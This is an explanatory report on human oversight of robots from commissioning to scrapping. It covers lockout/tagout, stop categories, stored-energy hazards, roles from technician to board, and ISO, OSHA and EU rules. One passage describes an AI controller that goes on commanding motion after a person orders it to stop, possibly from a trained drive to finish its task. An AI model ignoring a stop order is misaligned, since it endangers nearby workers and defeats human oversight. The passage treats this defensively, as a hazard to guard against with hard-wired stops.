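# Human oversight of advanced robots from deployment to retirement: technicians, procedures and reporting to company boards

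## Robots, their working life and who is responsible for them

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, most often a jointed arm, that moves parts or tools. Factories use robots to weld, paint, pack and assemble. Related machines carry stock through warehouses, drive on public roads or walk on two legs. "Advanced robots" is a convenient name for all these machines, which sense their surroundings, compute a response and move with enough force or freedom to injure people.

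Human oversight of these machines consists of the arrangements by which people approve a robot for work, watch it, stop it, repair it, allow it to restart and finally take it out of service (decommission it). Most of these arrangements concern robots in use, and decommissioning gets far less attention. Nobody appears to have studied it on its own, and the available information comes mainly from manufacturers' manuals, maintenance rules and accidents in related work.

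### From design to disposal

A robot's arm is only part of what can hurt someone. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote for its inspectors, lists four components of a robot system: the manipulator (the arm), the control system, the teach pendant (a handheld device for programming) and the end-effector (the gripper, torch or other tool at the end of the arm). A robot cell also includes conveyors, work tables and a fence. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the cell protects employees by keeping them away from the robot while it operates.

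The International Organization for Standardization publishes the main safety standard for such cells, ISO 10218-2. The current edition (ISO, 2025) covers design, integration, commissioning, operation, maintenance, decommissioning and disposal. It excludes service robots, any setting open to the public and, where an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, the hazards of the platform's travel. A delivery robot or a humanoid in a shop goes through much the same stages, but other rules apply to it, or none do.

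ABB's IRB 120, a six-axis arm that weighs 25 kg and reaches 580 mm, is a convenient machine to follow through those stages. ABB's *Product manual IRB 120* (2022) roughly follows the order of the arm's life. ABB designs the arm to a companion standard for bare robots, which don't yet have a tool, a fence or an assigned task.

An integrator is the firm that supplies a robot's tools, guards and controls and combines them with the robot. ABB holds the integrator responsible for the safety of the whole system and requires it to carry out a risk assessment. The fence, for example, must withstand the force of the arm and the impact of a load that the arm drops or releases at full speed.

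The next stage is commissioning, the tests and approvals between installation and work. OSHA expects the integrator to run a site acceptance test and the employer to verify it before the first start. ABB wants someone to check the program at reduced speed, under manual control, before anyone switches the arm to automatic. The speed limit in manual mode is 250 mm per second, which OSHA considers slow enough for a person to get out of the way. OSHA also warns employers against relying only on the integrator's word or a visual check of the cell. Some protections exist only as software settings, so it recommends comparing checksums (short codes computed from the safety settings) to see whether anyone has changed the settings since the last inspection.

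In operation, the arm repeats its cycle and people stay outside the guarded space. This repetition can mislead even an operator with years on the same cell, who may never have seen some of what the robot can do. OSHA points out that complex programs contain movements that occur only occasionally, and that one program can call another with a different speed or position.

Technicians work within reach of the robot's arm during maintenance. ABB requires them to switch off electrical, pneumatic and hydraulic power for repairs, but fault-finding sometimes needs the power on. Safety circuits may then be muted or disconnected, and ABB warns that the arm can move unexpectedly at any time. OSHA cites studies in Sweden and Japan, without giving rates, which indicated that many robot accidents happen during installation, testing, programming and repair rather than normal operation.

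When a robot arm is taken out of service, ABB requires a risk assessment before the work begins. Whoever scraps the arm must remove the batteries, which explode under a blowtorch, and the gearbox oil and grease, which catch fire. They must also support the arm before removing a motor, or the arm will collapse.

### What changes at retirement

The decommissioning chapter in ABB's manual takes up four of 260 pages, and half of those cover materials and recycling. ABB added the warnings about scrapping a robot only in the manual's eighth revision. OSHA recommends a risk assessment at each stage of a robot's development, but its list of stages ends with operation and maintenance. This thin coverage matters more because retirement differs from ordinary maintenance in four ways.

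A crew has to take down the fence around a robot arm to lift it out, which also removes the door switches and light beams that stopped the robot when somebody walked in. The crew then relies on procedures instead of this hardware for protection. It also removes the bolts that hold the robot to the floor, and ABB warns that an arm without them is mechanically unstable.

While a cell is being dismantled, the crew also cannot rely on the usual program to predict how the robot will move. OSHA says a robot's movement is predictable if the workpiece and the environment stay constant, but that a change in either can affect it. The crew makes such a change each time it removes a sensor, clamp or conveyor. The crew may also need the robot to make movements that weren't used in production. For example, ABB recommends a folded shipping position as the most stable one, and somebody may have to power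 up the arm to get it there.

By this time the robot may no longer stand where the integrator put it. OSHA advises a separate risk assessment even for identical robots in one plant, since one may stand next to a wall and another next to a walkway. By that reasoning, the original assessment no longer applies to a robot that has been moved since commissioning. ABB asks owners who store a robot to reset its safety devices to their delivery state, presumably so that the next user does not run it with limits chosen for another job.

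Finally, the people who knew the machine may have left, and the machine has aged. ABB cautions that a used robot does not perform as it did on delivery and that its springs, brakes and bearings may be worn or broken. Some robots also have a balancing device, a unit of compressed springs that offsets the weight of the arm. In *Decommissioning of balancing device* (2013), ABB warns that trying to open one could be lethal and asks the owner to make sure that the scrapping contractor knows about the energy in the springs. The owner can do this only if someone at the plant still knows that the robot has the device.

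### Who decides, and what each can know

OSHA addresses its advice to manufacturers, integrators and employers. An employer is usually a company, so someone inside it has to approve the robots and stop them. Companies divide this work among posts at several levels. The least familiar is the accountable executive, the named senior manager who answers for the robots' safety and controls the money and staff needed for it. Titles vary, and small firms merge several posts into one. The table shows a common arrangement, in rising order of formal authority.

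| Role | Typically decides | Can know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | When to run, pause or stop the robot in its ordinary cycle | How it moves on a normal day, new noises, odd pauses, near misses |
| Technician | How to carry out a repair, and whether the machine is safe to touch | The worn brake, the bypassed door switch, the places where manual and machine disagree |
| Engineer | Programs, safety settings, changes to the cell, technical conditions for a return to service | Drawings, logs and settings; less about what a night shift does to keep the line moving |
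| Safety manager | Procedures, permits and training; in many firms, whether to suspend work | Patterns across cells and incidents; little about what nobody reports |
| Accountable executive | Budgets, staffing, production targets, when to retire a robot | Summaries and costs, plus whatever he or she goes to the floor to see |
| Board committee | Which safety reports it wants, how often and from whom | Reports, audits and answers to its own questions |
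| Board | Who runs the company, how much risk it accepts, the largest spending | Mostly what the committee and the executives pass on |

Roles further down the table have more authority but less first-hand knowledge. A technician who notices that a brake lets the arm sag may be the only person in the company who knows, but has no power to buy a new brake or postpone a production target. The executive has that power but will not learn of the problem unless someone reports it. Escalation means passing such problems up by a set route and within a set time. Directors depend on it more than anyone, and courts have ruled on how far they must go to inform themselves.

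Three outside parties share responsibility for a robot with its owner. The manufacturer chooses the design and writes the instructions. It knows what is inside a sealed spring unit but almost nothing about the floor where the robot has stood for fifteen years. ABB, for example, disclaims liability for injuries from a robot run with defective or displaced safety devices, and it does not guarantee against injury even if the owner follows every instruction. The integrator decides how the cell fits together and knows it as it was at handover. OSHA makes the integrator responsible for completing the risk assessment before commissioning and giving the results to the employer, who must then keep the cell compliant. The regulator sets minimum rules, inspects and penalises. Its inspectors may spend only a short time in a plant and otherwise rely on records, complaints and injury reports.

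Responsibility for retiring a robot is less clear. ABB requires the integrator to assess the risks of installation. It also requires a risk assessment for decommissioning but doesn't specify who must do it, and the integrator's contract may have ended years earlier. In the United States, the task falls to the employer under its general duty to keep the workplace safe. In practice, this means the person the company has named for it, though it may not have named anyone.

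### Three kinds of unexpected behaviour

When a robot surprises the people who work near it, they tend to say it moved by itself. They could be describing any of three different events, and the right response to one can be useless or harmful in another.

One hazard is the release of stored energy from a machine that everyone thought had none left. After the supply is cut off, energy remains in raised weights, springs, pressurised cylinders, capacitors and batteries. A falling arm is the common case. Brakes hold the joints of an unpowered arm, and Epson's *Manipulator Labels* shows a warning on both the robot and the optional brake release unit that the arm can fall under its own weight. ABB warns that an arm can drop fast when someone releases its brakes, and that doing this to free a trapped person can make the injury worse. Springs are less visible than a raised arm. ABB's *Decommissioning*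 instructs the scrapping contractor to cut the spring coils of a balancing device from a safe distance, because each cut throws out sparks and flames. An emergency stop does nothing in any of these cases, because there is no command to interrupt. People have to keep clear, support whatever can fall, and drain or restrain the energy before anyone touches the machine.

Another is motion that a working control system commands. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its normal signal, the robot resumed its programmed path, and the arm struck the worker. The control system worked as programmed, but the worker did not know what the program would do. In such a case, staff should first use the emergency stop, then isolate the robot before anyone goes in. An engineer then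 has to find the signal, setting or line of program that produced the movement.

The newest case involves an AI controller, a learned model (such as a large language model) that chooses some or all of a robot's actions. Such a controller may keep issuing motion commands after a person tells it to stop. The instruction may not have reached the model, the model may have misinterpreted it, or training may have left the model disposed to finish its task. These causes look the same to the technician. Unlike in an ordinary program fault, the instruction to stop was itself an input to the software, and it failed. The person should not rely on repeating it through the same channel and needs a stop that does not pass through the model, such as a hard-wired circuit that removes power from the motors, followed by isolation. Engineers then need the logs and the exact version of the model, and nobody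 should restart the robot under that model until they have an explanation. OSHA's chapter, written with older machines in mind, mentions software that adjusts a robot's programming in response to its sensors and notes in general terms that it can add hazards.

One case can also lead to another. For example, a technician who cuts the power to stop an AI controller may release a load that the motors were holding up.

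### Stopping, isolating and restarting

A stopped robot can still be ready to move. During a safety-rated monitored stop, one arrangement for robots that share space with people, the motors keep their power while the arm waits. According to OSHA, the arm may resume without anyone pressing a restart button, provided the system can assure that no workers remain in the space. Isolating a robot means physically disconnecting it from every energy source so that no command can start it again.

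Lockout/tagout is the procedure by which workers isolate a machine, lock it off, release any remaining energy and check the result. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US rule on making machines safe for servicing, counts a circuit breaker, disconnect switch, line valve or solid block as an energy isolating device, but not push buttons, selector switches or other control-circuit devices. An emergency stop is normally a push button in a control circuit, so pressing one does not make a robot safe to dismantle. The rule also treats a machine as energised while it contains stored energy, even when it is unplugged. This matters for mobile robots and humanoids because they carry batteries.

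Isolating a robot carelessly creates new dangers. For example, a gripper can drop its load if it loses air pressure. OSHA therefore requires an orderly shutdown before isolation, so that stopping the robot does not add to the hazard.

Turning a machine off, locking it off and stopping a job call for different permissions. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, says in a directive that a machine may be turned off by both "affected" employees, who operate it or work in the area during servicing, and "authorized" employees, who service it. Under the federal rule, only authorized employees may lock it off. Stop-work authority is a worker's right to halt a job on safety grounds without asking permission. It applies even when the robot has no power, as when a rigger sees that the crew is about to lift an arm whose balancing device nobody has identified.

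Restart authority is the right to let halted work, or a halted robot, resume. Fewer people should have it than have the right to stop work, because someone can lose a hand in a mistaken restart, whereas a needless stop only loses some production. The person who restarts must also know that everybody is out of the machine and that the cause of the stop is gone. OSHA lists time pressure among the sources of robot hazards, because people in a hurry to resume miss maintenance steps and overlook where their colleagues are standing.

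Companies can also let people restart a robot without noticing that they have done so. In another of OSHA's accident examples, a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally turned on the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA suggests as possible causes a missing or faulty lockout, a switch that was too easy to reach, and a robot that moved simply because its power came on. Whatever the company's procedures said, anyone who could bump that switch could restart the robot. The federal rule requires an authorised employee to inspect the area and the machine before energy is restored, and other workers must be taught not to try to restart a machine under lockout.

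A robot that is being scrapped still needs someone with the authority to restart it. If the crew has to drive the arm into its shipping position, perhaps after the fence has been taken down, a named person should approve that one movement and withdraw the approval once the arm is folded and the power supply is locked off.

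## How a technician makes a robot safe to touch

A technician who changes a motor or permanently removes an arm will at some point put a hand where the robot could crush it. Lockout/tagout is meant to prevent that injury. OSHA made it a federal rule in 1989 for servicing and maintenance, with examples that include constructing, installing, adjusting and modifying a machine. The examples don't include dismantling, but the list is open-ended, and a crew that takes a robot apart faces the hazards the rule covers, an unexpected start-up or a release of stored energy. The rule's exclusion of construction work is a more difficult gap, because a contractor who strips out a whole production line may regard the job as construction.

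### From preparation to verification

Before anyone turns off a welding robot to replace its shoulder motor, the technician must know what kinds of energy the robot holds, how much of each, and how to control them. The sources would be the electrical supply, compressed air for the clamps, the weight of the arm and perhaps a spring balancer. OSHA requires a written procedure with specific steps for shutting down, isolating, blocking and testing the machine. An employer may do without one only if the machine meets eight conditions, including a single energy source and no stored energy that could endanger anyone, so a robot with an arm that can fall needs a written procedure.

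The technician then notifies the affected employees and shuts the robot down with the ordinary stop control. Lowering the arm onto a support before shutdown is not part of the rule, but it makes the later steps much easier.

Next, the technician isolates the robot by opening the main electrical disconnect and closing the air valve, and does the same for any conveyor or welding supply that could hurt someone in the same spot. The technician puts a lock on each of these devices. The lock must identify the person who fitted it and be strong enough that forcing it takes bolt cutters or a similar tool. If a device has no place for a lock, the employer must use a tag, which is a warning label on a tie with a minimum strength of 50 pounds. A tag does not physically hold a switch open, and OSHA requires employers to teach workers that tags may give a false sense of security.

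Once the locks are on, the technician releases or restrains the energy still stored in the machine. The rule's non-binding sample procedure lists grounding, repositioning, blocking and bleeding down as ways to do this. If energy could build up again, for instance because a leaking valve slowly refills a cylinder, the technician must keep checking until the job ends or the energy can no longer build up.

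The last step in the sample procedure is verification. The technician checks that nobody is exposed, presses the normal start button, confirms that nothing happens and returns the control to "off". This tests the electrical isolation well but is a poor test of other hazards. An unsupported raised arm with sound brakes, for example, will stay still during the test and then fall when the technician removes the brake. The technician therefore needs to check supports and pressure gauges separately.

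### Whose lock it is

OSHA requires different training for different groups of employees. Authorised employees, who fit the locks, must learn to recognise each source of hazardous energy, and must know its type and magnitude and how to isolate it. Affected employees must learn the purpose and use of the energy control procedure. The employer must retrain both groups when a change in the machine presents a new hazard. Retirement would usually count as such a change, because removing a fence or a balancer exposes people to dangers they did not face during production.

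Each worker has a personal lock and ordinarily removes it himself or herself. A group lockbox preserves this rule when several people work on one robot. One lock secures each disconnect and valve, the keys go into a box, and every worker puts a personal lock on the box, so nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has finished. One authorised employee has primary responsibility for the group and must be able to find out who is still exposed. If more than one crew is involved, the employer must also name someone to coordinate them. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (1990), a now-archived instruction to inspectors, forbids employees to fit a personal lock for a colleague.

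The employer also needs a set procedure for shift changes that keeps workers protected throughout. In the simplest method, the incoming technician fits a lock before the outgoing one removes theirs. Retiring a robot over several days will involve many such handovers, and each new crew has to learn which loads and springs the previous crew has already made safe.

Technicians sometimes go home with the key to a lock that is still on the machine. The employer may then have the lock removed under a documented procedure, after confirming that its owner is not on the site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the owner knows about the removal before they resume work there. Otherwise, the owner could reach into a machine they believe is still locked.

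Outside contractors and the host company must tell each other about their lockout procedures. This is important at retirement, when the people dismantling the robot may never have seen it before.

At least once a year, an authorised employee who does not use a procedure must inspect how others use it and correct what is wrong. According to the OSHA instruction of 1990, a procedure used less than once a year needs inspection only when it is used. A company may dismantle a particular robot only once, so the first inspection of the dismantling procedure can take place during the only job it was written for. Walking the crew through the steps beforehand would be an easy precaution.

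OSHA does not require lockout for minor tool changes and adjustments during normal production if they are routine, repetitive and integral to that production, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Changing a worn welding tip might qualify, but replacing a shoulder motor would not. Dismantling a robot cannot qualify because production has ended.

### Three ways to stop, and what each leaves on

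Machine-safety standards sort stops into three categories. In a category 0 stop, the control system immediately cuts power to the motors, and the brakes halt the arm wherever it is. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until they have slowed the arm in a controlled way, then cuts the power. In a category 2 stop, the motors halt the arm and stay powered. Emergency stops are category 0 or 1. The safety-rated monitored stop is category 2, according to OSHA, which cites NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery.

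A category 2 stop leaves the drives live and isolates nothing, so the technician depends on sensors and software to keep the arm still. If the arm moves during the standstill, the safety system triggers an immediate stop, but only after the arm has moved.

Category 0 and 1 stops remove power from the motors, but they don't isolate the robot. A relay in the control circuit cuts the power, and the same circuit can restore it when somebody resets the stop. No lock prevents a colleague from doing so. The cable into the cabinet is still live, and the air lines are still pressurized. None of the three stop categories secures a load that could fall under gravity.

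### The arm that can still fall

The energy in a raised load is its mass times the acceleration of gravity times the height through which it can fall. Take an arm section of 200 kg whose centre of mass can drop 1.5 m:

E = m × g × h = 200 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 1.5 m ≈ 2,940 J, or about 2.9 kJ.

This formula does not include the electrical supply, so locking it off does not change the result. In free fall, the section would drop in just over half a second and reach about 5.4 m/s, more than twenty times the speed limit for manual mode. If something stopped it within 5 cm, the average force would be roughly 60 kN, the weight of about six tonnes. A real arm swings about a joint and loses some energy to friction in the gearbox, but that friction is not a reliable safeguard. For comparison, ABB's entire IRB 120 robot, which weighs 25 kg, would release about 140 J if it fell through its full reach of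 580 mm.

On many robots, the brake that holds a joint is inside the motor, so unbolting the motor may remove the only thing keeping the arm up. To prevent a fall, the technician lowers the arm onto a stand or supports its weight with a crane, a block or the manufacturer's locking pin before loosening any bolts.

Gravity is only one of the stores that a lock leaves untouched.

| Store | Why it remains after lockout | How to make it safe |
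|---|---|---|
| Counterbalance (springs or compressed gas) | It keeps pushing against the arm's weight, and may drive the arm upwards once the crew removes a heavy tool or forearm | Pin the arm or relieve the balancer as the manufacturer directs, before removing any weight |
| Springs in grippers, brakes and tool changers | They hold their force without any supply | Restrain or unload them before opening the housing |
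| Compressed air and hydraulic fluid | Pressure stays trapped between a closed valve and a cylinder | Support whatever the pressure holds up, bleed the line, read the gauge |
| Capacitors in the motor drives | They keep their charge after the disconnect opens | Wait the stated time, then measure the voltage |
| Batteries | The cells are themselves the source | Disconnect them, cover the terminals, move them away |

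Releasing one kind of stored energy can release another. OSHA warns that a ruptured or leaking hydraulic line can lose the pressure that holds up an arm, so a technician who bleeds the line before supporting the arm could make it fall.

The amounts of stored energy also differ widely. A 1,000-microfarad capacitor charged to 600 volts holds 180 joules (half the capacitance times the voltage squared), far less than the raised arm, but it can kill by shock. A 48-volt battery rated at 20 ampere-hours holds about 3.5 million joules, more than a thousand times as much as the arm. Separate federal rules on electrical safety govern contact with live parts, so a crew needs more than the lockout procedure when it opens a drive cabinet or a battery case.

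### Work that needs the power on

Technicians need the robot powered to teach it a new path, and for some fault-finding inside the fence. For such work OSHA wants the robot in manual mode, with the person inside controlling it through an enabling device, usually a three-position switch on the teach pendant. The robot moves only while the worker holds the switch in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it, because a frightened person is likely to do one or the other. Another common safeguard, single point of control, prevents anyone from overriding the pendant from another panel.

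These measures are weaker than a lock because they all depend on the control system, and some of the safeguards that work in automatic mode may be inactive in manual mode. OSHA also describes "attended program verification", in which a person stands within the robot's restricted space while it runs its task at full programmed speed. An enabling switch does not protect against a worn brake, because releasing the switch stops the motors and the brake then has to hold the arm.

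The lockout rule lets workers restore power to test or position a machine, for example to drive a retired arm into its shipping position. Workers clear away the tools, make sure that everyone is out or safely positioned, remove the locks and energise the machine. When the movement is finished, they cut the power and repeat the lockout before anyone resumes work. The OSHA instruction of 1990 allowed this only for as long as the test or movement takes. A repair with several tests therefore requires workers to unlock and relock the machine several times, and a crew in a hurry will be tempted to leave the locks off between tests.

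### A robot without a wall plug

OSHA's rule does not apply to small machines with a cord if unplugging the machine controls the hazard and the technician has exclusive control of the plug. Under a 1990 OSHA instruction, exclusive control meant holding the plug, keeping it within arm's reach and in sight, or putting a lock on it.

A mobile robot runs on its battery, so it can still drive over someone's foot when it is off its charger. The power button on its casing is usually a control device that does not isolate the battery. A dispatcher in another room, or the fleet software, may also send the robot a new task over the network while the technician is beside it. The robot needs a battery disconnect that accepts a lock. If it has none, the closest alternative is to remove the battery, or to unplug the battery connector and lock it so that nobody can reconnect it.

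Since January 1990, OSHA has required the energy-isolating devices on newly installed machines to accept a lock. A mobile robot that needs no setup may not count as "installed", so it would be prudent for a buyer to require a lockable disconnect in the purchase contract.

### When "off" is not a safe state

An industrial arm is reasonably stable with its power off and its brakes on, provided nobody takes it apart. A two-legged robot is not stable without power while standing, because its motors constantly correct its balance. If a category 0 stop cuts their power, the robot falls. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 m releases about 550 J, and it may land on the person who pressed the stop button.

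A category 1 stop could let the robot kneel or sit down before the power goes off, but this takes time, clear floor space and working balance control. A category 2 stop keeps the robot upright with its motors live. With either stop, the people nearby depend on the control system, which may be what has failed. A hard-wired stop doesn't depend on the control system, but it makes the robot fall. No stop category removes this trade-off, so the choice has to depend on where the robot works and who stands near it.

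For planned work, the technician can keep the robot from falling by hanging it from a hoist or laying it in a cradle before cutting the power. The technician then disconnects the battery, and should expect any joint without a brake to go slack and the limbs to fold. If a robot misbehaves in a room with no hoist, people should move farther away than the robot is tall before somebody cuts its power, unless it is already hurting someone.

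Other machines present milder versions of the problem. An electromagnetic gripper drops its load when the current stops. A driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane may cause a collision. Somebody has to decide what each robot's safe state is before it starts operating, because the person at the stop button will not have time to work it out.

### The dispute over control circuits

Some employers have long argued that modern control circuits are as safe as a lock on a disconnect. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2019), OSHA acknowledged that the technology had improved since 1989 and asked under what conditions, if any, such circuits could replace isolating devices. Supporters argue that the circuits are redundant and check themselves, so if one relay fails, another still cuts the power and the system reports the fault. They also expect productivity to rise, since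 a technician can secure the machine more quickly.

The best-documented example comes from a steel mill. In April 2016 OSHA granted Nucor Steel Connecticut a permanent variance, or formal permission to depart from the rule, for grinding the rolls on a mill stand. Nucor used a "trapped key" system, in which only the employee holding a single key could restart the machine. The key went into a group lockbox, and monitored safety relays kept the power off. OSHA examined the complete system and concluded that workers kept personal control over the restart and could verify the shutdown by trying to start the machine, and that exposed workers were easy to identify. It also found that an internal fault, such as a welded relay contact, would not cause a critical failure without alerting workers.

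The variance supports only a narrow claim because OSHA approved one engineered system for one task, after asking the company follow-up questions. Many plants with a safety relay and a reset button have nothing comparable. The Federal Register notice also acknowledges that control-circuit devices may not permit easy visual confirmation. A worker can see a padlock on an open switch but not the state of a relay inside a cabinet.

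OSHA believed that employers typically used control-circuit devices for tasks such as machine setup, which are too large for the minor-servicing exemption but need neither extensive disassembly nor entry into places that are hard to escape quickly. Retiring a robot does involve extensive disassembly, and the crew will also disconnect the relays, sensors and cabinet on which such a system depends. Once the crew removes an arm's brake, no control circuit can hold the arm up. Even a first-rate control circuit is therefore a poor substitute for isolation at this stage.

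OSHA has been slow to revise its lockout/tagout standard. In June 2023 the agency listed the revision among its "long-term actions" and set a target of August 2024 for a proposal, according to Safety+Health's *Lockout/tagout update now “long-term” action in latest regulatory agenda* (2023). The July 2026 agenda gives a target of November 2026, according to Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* (2026). Lockout/tagout was the fourth most frequently cited OSHA standard in fiscal year 2025, according to the same article, but the ranking does not show how many citations involved robots.

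In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA classes the revision as deregulatory and argues that the current rule impedes innovation. The entry lists the risks, costs and benefits as still under development, and it does not yet address the effect on injuries. A proposal would only open public comment. Until OSHA issues a final rule that changes the definition, a push button or a safety relay does not count as isolation, and an employer who wants to rely on one for work that requires lockout needs a variance like Nucor's.

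## What laws and standards require of companies that put robots to work

Employers are responsible for lockout/tagout, which applies when somebody services a robot. Other rules cover the robot's design, checks before it starts work and reporting after an injury. Some of these rules are laws, but most of the technical detail is in voluntary standards.

### Duties of the manufacturer and the integrator

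ISO revised both parts of its industrial-robot standard, ISO 10218, in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) is for manufacturers and treats the robot as partly completed machinery. Its requirements begin with a risk assessment and cover how the robot holds its position, what happens when it loses power and how to prevent an unexpected start. They also cover moving the arm without drive power, which rescuers may have to do to free a trapped person.

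ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) requires integrators to assess the whole "robot application", a term that now includes the workpieces, the program and the supporting machinery. A new program therefore changes the application that the integrator assessed, even if the arm stays the same. ISO also avoids calling an arm that shares space with people a "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. For example, an arm with an empty gripper may bump into a person harmlessly but cut them when it holds a sheet of steel.

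The integrator must then verify that the cell matches its design and validate that the protection works in practice. The checks cover guards, protective devices, safety settings and, where the robot may touch people, the limits on contact. An annex describes ways to do these checks.

Part 2 also requires an instruction handbook, with separate headings for abnormal situations, remote interventions and decommissioning. Decommissioning shares one page of the 223-page standard with three other topics. Part 1 has no separate heading for decommissioning in its requirements for the manufacturer's handbook, although ABB covers it anyway.

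ISO 10218 excludes military, police, medical and underwater robots, as well as service robots and machines in public places. Part 1 also does not apply to robots built before its publication, according to CSA Group's *Industrial robots, robot applications, and robot cells* (2026), the Canadian adoption of the text. That excludes most robots that will reach retirement in the next few years. Their owners can look to the 2011 edition of Part 2, which already addressed decommissioning, according to ANSI.

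### Duties of the company that uses the robot

ISO directs its requirements mainly at manufacturers and integrators and lists employers among the parties that can be affected. The 2012 American edition contained no requirements or guidance for the user, who is responsible for safety once the robot is running, according to the Robotic Industries Association's *Technical Report for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (2019). The association, a trade group, used the report to advise users on training, modifications and contracts with integrators, but a technical report cannot impose requirements.

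The Association for Advancing Automation's 2025 robot safety standard, R15.06, adopts both parts of the ISO standard and adds a third for users, approved in October 2025, according to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026). Part 3 covers operating procedures, risk management and continuing safety practices (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Parts 1 and 2 take up 374 of the 403 pages, leaving at most 29 for Part 3. The new edition of Canada's standard, CSA Z434, also includes a part for end users, according to *New CSA Z434 Robot Standard*, a training session from WSPS, an Ontario safety organisation. ANSI lists a separate standard, dated 2026, on user responsibilities for industrial mobile robots.

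None of these documents is US federal law. According to OSHA's *Robotics* page, the agency has no specific standard for robotics, and the consensus standards are not OSHA regulations. A US employer must follow the lockout rule, the general rules on machine guarding and electrical safety, and the general duty to remove recognised hazards. States that run their own OSHA-approved programmes can set stricter rules. Ignoring Part 3 is not in itself a federal violation, but an inspector can use a published standard as evidence that the industry recognised a hazard. A buyer can make the standard binding on an integrator by writing it into the contract.

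### Robots that have to balance

The existing standards do not fully cover humanoid robots in factories. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that must balance, according to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, which presents the proposal for a new standard.

ISO's draft standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. ISO expects to publish the standard by mid-2028, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in July 2026.

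Manufacturers are meanwhile deciding for themselves how to make a robot's fall less dangerous. The founder of Neura Robotics told the Journal that the company's 176-pound, two-legged robot tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This may reduce the area in which people are at risk, but the claim is the company's own.

The new standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, and it will omit robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It will also cover only the robot itself. ISO plans a second part on integration, but until that is published, an integrator who installs a humanoid will have to assemble a safety case from standards written for other machines.

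### The EU Machinery Regulation

European Union law sets basic safety requirements for machines. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must address risks over a machine's whole foreseeable life, including dismantling, disabling and scrapping, so a robot's manufacturer has to plan for its retirement at the design stage.

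Some machines keep changing their behaviour after sale because their software continues to learn. The manufacturer's risk assessment must account for these changes, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association CEMA. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour evolves, an outside body must assess it, according to a summary by the European Parliament.

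The regulation also provides for a human supervisor of autonomous mobile machines. The machine sends the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor can remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, allows no other remote commands. The supervisor may use these commands only while able to see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and while the protective devices are working. A machine that needs this supervisory function must not run when the function is inactive. A company therefore cannot let a dispatcher who sees only a fault code restart a machine remotely.

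Two record-keeping requirements matter when a robot is retired. Software-based safety systems must allow data on their safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, and the log of interventions and safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. These records let manufacturers demonstrate compliance to authorities. Annex III does not specify who keeps them after the robot is scrapped, so a crew that wipes the controller at retirement could destroy data that an authority may still request.

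These duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors. A company that only uses robots takes on the manufacturer's duties if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. The definition includes digital changes, so replacing the AI model that steers a robot could qualify.

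### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties for "high-risk" AI between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

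Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately. Article 73 then requires the provider to report the incident to the authorities.

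The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed how the AI Act applies to robots. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, effective 27 July 2026. Sectoral law governs AI in Section B products, and most of the Act does not apply to them directly. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

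The Omnibus's third article, reproduced in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the requirements to carry over. They include the section containing Article 14 on human oversight, as well as Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (incident reports). Manufacturers will therefore have to make human oversight possible. The list omits Article 26, which requires users to appoint competent people with authority and to suspend a dangerous system.

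High-risk systems outside Section B remain directly under the Act. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that remain in Section A, including medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A hospital with an AI-guided surgical robot could therefore have Article 26 duties that a factory with a much stronger robot arm does not have.

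The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety function", which helps decide what counts as high-risk. The provider's stated purpose must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant solely for automation or performance does not qualify. An AI controller sold to move boxes faster would not qualify either, even though it could swing an arm into someone. The 2024 definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, and the recital explaining the change does not expressly remove that ground. Manufacturers and regulators are therefore likely to disagree about such controllers.

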